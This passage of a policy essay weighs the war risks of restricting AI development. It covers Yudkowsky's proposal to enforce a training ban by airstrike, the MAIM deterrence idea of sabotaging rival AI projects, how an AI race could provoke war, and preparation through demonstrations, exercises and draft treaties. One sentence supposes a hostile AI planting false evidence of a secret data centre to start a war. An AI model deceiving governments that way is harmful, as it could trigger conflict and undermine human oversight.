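The moral objection to provoking a crisis does not depend on any of these numbers. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even if the calculation is correct. Here, the estimates are mostly guesswork. Some philosophers reject that rule and judge actions only by their results, but they should still distrust this calculation, because the people who found it convincing would tend to be those who had overestimated the benefit.

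### Enforcing a ban by force

Accepting some risk of war is different from provoking or hoping for one, and governments do it whenever they promise to defend an ally. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2026) reports expert forecasts that put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030 at 1.3 percent. The estimate is 3.4 percent if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the region and 1.1 percent if it does not. If those figures are roughly right, an ordinary decision about defence could triple the risk. A policy for restricting AI deserves scrutiny for its effect on that risk too.

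The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *TIME* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023). An open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which he thought far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for armed forces, and a limit on compute that would fall as algorithms improved. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

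He was proposing conventional strikes and accepting the risk of nuclear retaliation, though many readers thought he was calling for the use of nuclear weapons. In his 2026 essay he calls the taboo on using nuclear weapons first one of the great triumphs of the postwar era. He had once imagined aloud a treaty that the United States and China would enforce with nuclear weapons, but he has since withdrawn the remark and apologised for it. A reader quotes his statement in the comments under that essay.

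He distinguishes lawful force from the kind of violence that frightened people after the attack on Altman's house. Lawful force, he says, comes from a short list of known sources under published rules, so people can predict it and avoid it. In his example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. The great powers would first warn it plainly that they feared for their lives and would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons if it stayed open. He doubts North Korea would then start a nuclear war it could not survive. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when one government did not believe another would fight.

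How reasonable this seems depends largely on how likely one thinks AI is to kill everyone. One commenter on the *TIME* article put the risk below 20 percent and thought the plan made sense for somebody who put it above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" otherwise. Another commenter pointed to Israel's air strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected Syrian one in 2007, neither of which led to a war. But Israel has nuclear weapons and Iraq and Syria did not, so these cases are weak evidence about attacking a nuclear power.

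A commenter on a copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that authorises force against a country that has not signed it, unless that country attacks first. The commenter also noted that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was unlawful. Yudkowsky accepts that his proposal would be extraordinary, but thinks that without the strike Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. By contrast, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the attack turned a slow and uncertain Iraqi effort into a determined secret one.

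Other critics doubt that threats would work on a proud and well-armed country. If China ordered the United States to close its AI laboratories or face air strikes, Washington would almost certainly refuse, partly because giving in would invite more demands. It might hide its data centres and develop AI faster. False evidence of a secret data centre, perhaps planted by a hostile AI, could also start a war.

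In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say a leader might gamble if AI seemed to offer a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. But they think no leader who understood that building superintelligence was suicide would want to race. If most great powers believed this and said so clearly, they argue, even a sceptical government would hesitate to defy them. They accept that signatories might still have to use limited military force against a country that rejected the ban, and they would accept a war if that country chose to escalate.

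The American strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 shows that a government will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but it is not a reassuring example of enforcement. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Within weeks it suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who then lost track of its enriched uranium. Destroying one AI data centre could similarly leave governments knowing less about where the remaining chips were.

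A threat of force would be most necessary against a government that did not believe AI was deadly, but that government would probably see the threat as an attempt to keep it weak. A coalition that included the main chipmaking countries could apply a great deal of pressure before threatening force, for instance by cutting off chips, spare parts and trade. Force makes most sense as a last resort within an agreement that the United States and China have both joined, and using it to bring about that agreement would be very dangerous.

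### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI that could dominate it, at first secretly and, if that failed, with open attacks on data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much from rushing towards superintelligence. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

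Unlike Yudkowsky's ban, this needs no treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors think something like it already exists and that governments should make it more stable. Governments could agree on which acts of sabotage are less serious than others, build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let each other inspect AI projects.

Critics doubt that MAIM is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side can strike back after an attack and so has no need to go first, whereas MAIM depends on striking before a rival's project succeeds. Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned in 2025 that this could make conflict more likely. The forecaster Peter Wildeford doubted that governments could see how close a rival was to succeeding, agree on what should trigger an attack, or be sure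 that sabotage would work. Sabotage might fail because a company can copy a model to another site, and better algorithms may let it use fewer chips.

Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that governments do not need perfect information. Large data centres are hard to hide, spies can learn a good deal from the people who work in them, and nuclear deterrence has also survived with unclear red lines. They think the alternatives, an open race or a treaty with no means of enforcement, are worse.

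The reply is stronger on detection than on escalation. In 1979, officers could check a false missile warning against other sensors within minutes. A government that suspected a secret breakthrough in AI might have to decide whether to attack based on a few intercepted messages, with no sensors to check them against. It could start a war by attacking too early, or lose the chance to stop the project by waiting too long. Inspections would reduce this danger, but two governments that trusted each other enough to allow them would already have much of what they needed for a treaty.

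### How the AI race could itself cause a war

The risk that restricting AI leads to war should be weighed against the risk that leaving it unrestricted does. Cotton-Barratt argues that very rapid AI progress could make a nuclear war more likely, even if nobody loses control of an AI. He imagines AI automating scientific research, so that new weapons arrive much faster than now.

He draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why rational governments fight when a deal would leave both better off. One reason is that a government may be unable to make a believable promise. A country about to gain overwhelming power could promise not to use it, but its rival would have no way to enforce the promise afterwards and may attack while it still can. A second reason is that governments have private information about their strengths, which they hide or exaggerate. They would have more to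 hide if their technology changed every few months.

AI could worsen both problems. It might give a country a way to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, which would remove the fear of retaliation that now restrains it. Fearing this, the rival might attack before the technology was ready. Leaders would also have to make decisions about weapons they barely understood, and could start a war by mistake.

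Cotton-Barratt does not estimate how likely any of this is. As a starting point, he suggests that AI might be as likely to cut the yearly risk of nuclear war tenfold as to raise it tenfold. If each outcome has a 50% chance, the average risk is about five times today's ((10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05).

This gives people who fear war a reason to want slower AI development, but he is wary of temporary pauses because some countries might continue in secret, and progress after the pause might be even more sudden. A well-timed pause could still help if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the danger. He also recommends that governments agree early to share the power that AI brings, as well as its wealth, so that no country sees war as its best option. AI tools for inspections and negotiations might make such agreements easier, though he expects the danger to rise before anyone trusts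 these tools enough to use them.

### Waiting, and what to do instead

Waiting for a disaster harms nobody directly and is easy to mistake for realism. Hinton predicts an AI Chernobyl without wishing for one. But someone who believes that nothing can be done before a disaster may stop trying to prevent it.

The disaster may also not come in time. If an event of the right kind had a 10 percent chance of happening each year, there would be a 59 percent chance of five years passing without one (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Over those years, better algorithms would make any restriction harder to enforce. Even if the event came, governments might respond badly.

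A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay pointed out that the agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and asked whether AI needs a catastrophe too. Some restrictions have not needed one. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals causing it, before most of the predicted skin cancers had happened. But the evidence was clear and chemical companies could sell substitutes, and neither is true of superintelligence today.

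Officials sometimes act on forecasts too. In the autumn of 2022, American intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops near Kherson. According to the Carnegie Endowment study, this estimate apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Everyone already knew what nuclear weapons could do, so a forecast about superintelligence would be harder to believe. Demonstrations, exercises and prepared plans can make such a danger easier to imagine and act on without anyone getting hurt.

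**Demonstrations.** In June 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film about a teenager who hacks into NORAD, and asked General Vessey whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Fifteen months later Reagan signed the first presidential directive on computer security. *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, upset him in the autumn of 1983, but its effect on his policies is much harder to establish.

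In the spring of 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who had been testing Anthropic's chatbot, took a box of test tubes to White House officials to show how AI might help somebody make a biological weapon. That October, President Biden's order on AI included measures on screening purchases of synthetic DNA, though Trump later revoked the order. The timing suggests that the demonstration had some influence, but officials had other reasons to worry about biological threats. Demonstrations can also backfire if researchers exaggerate what a model did, because officials may then trust the next warning less.

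The government exercise Proud Prophet seems to have changed senior officials' minds. According to War Room, Weinberger and Vessey found many of the ideas they had tested irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do, and they abandoned the early use of nuclear weapons. It probably helped that the officials who would make the decisions in a real war also made them in the exercise.

A 1997 exercise, Eligible Receiver, had a slower effect. A team from the US National Security Agency, playing hostile hackers, broke into Pentagon networks with tools that anyone could download. In February 1998, real intruders, including two Californian teenagers, broke into military systems. That minor incident gave officials a reason to fix the weaknesses they had seen in the exercise, and the Pentagon set up a joint command to defend its computers at the end of the year.

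Other exercises changed little. In 2019 the US health department simulated a flu pandemic that began in China, and found shortages of equipment and confusion about who was in charge. Both problems were still there when COVID-19 arrived a few months later. An AI exercise would therefore need to involve people with the power to act, and to make somebody responsible for fixing the problems it finds.

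A treaty text prepared before a crisis can speed up an agreement, but it cannot make rivals want one. Governments negotiated the 1986 convention on reporting nuclear accidents in a few months, partly because the IAEA had published guidelines for such reporting the year before Chernobyl. The 1963 test ban also drew on a draft from before the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Baruch Plan was ready early too, but it failed.

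Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has published a draft treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. Yudkowsky also says that when the people behind a proposed American ban on new data centres asked for his opinion, he told them that an AI built abroad would be just as dangerous. He says they later added a provision against exporting chips to countries without similar rules, though he claims only that his advice may plausibly have had an effect. This is still a better sign than the reception of his *TIME* article, which came up at a White House press briefing but did not lead any government to adopt its proposal.

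Emergency plans could be more modest than a treaty. A government could decide in advance who may order a company to stop a training run, how inspectors would confirm that it had stopped, and which foreign officials to call first. It could also set the conditions for ending the emergency, so that a temporary order did not become permanent by neglect. AI companies already rehearse their own responses to a disaster, and a government without plans of its own might have to rely on theirs.
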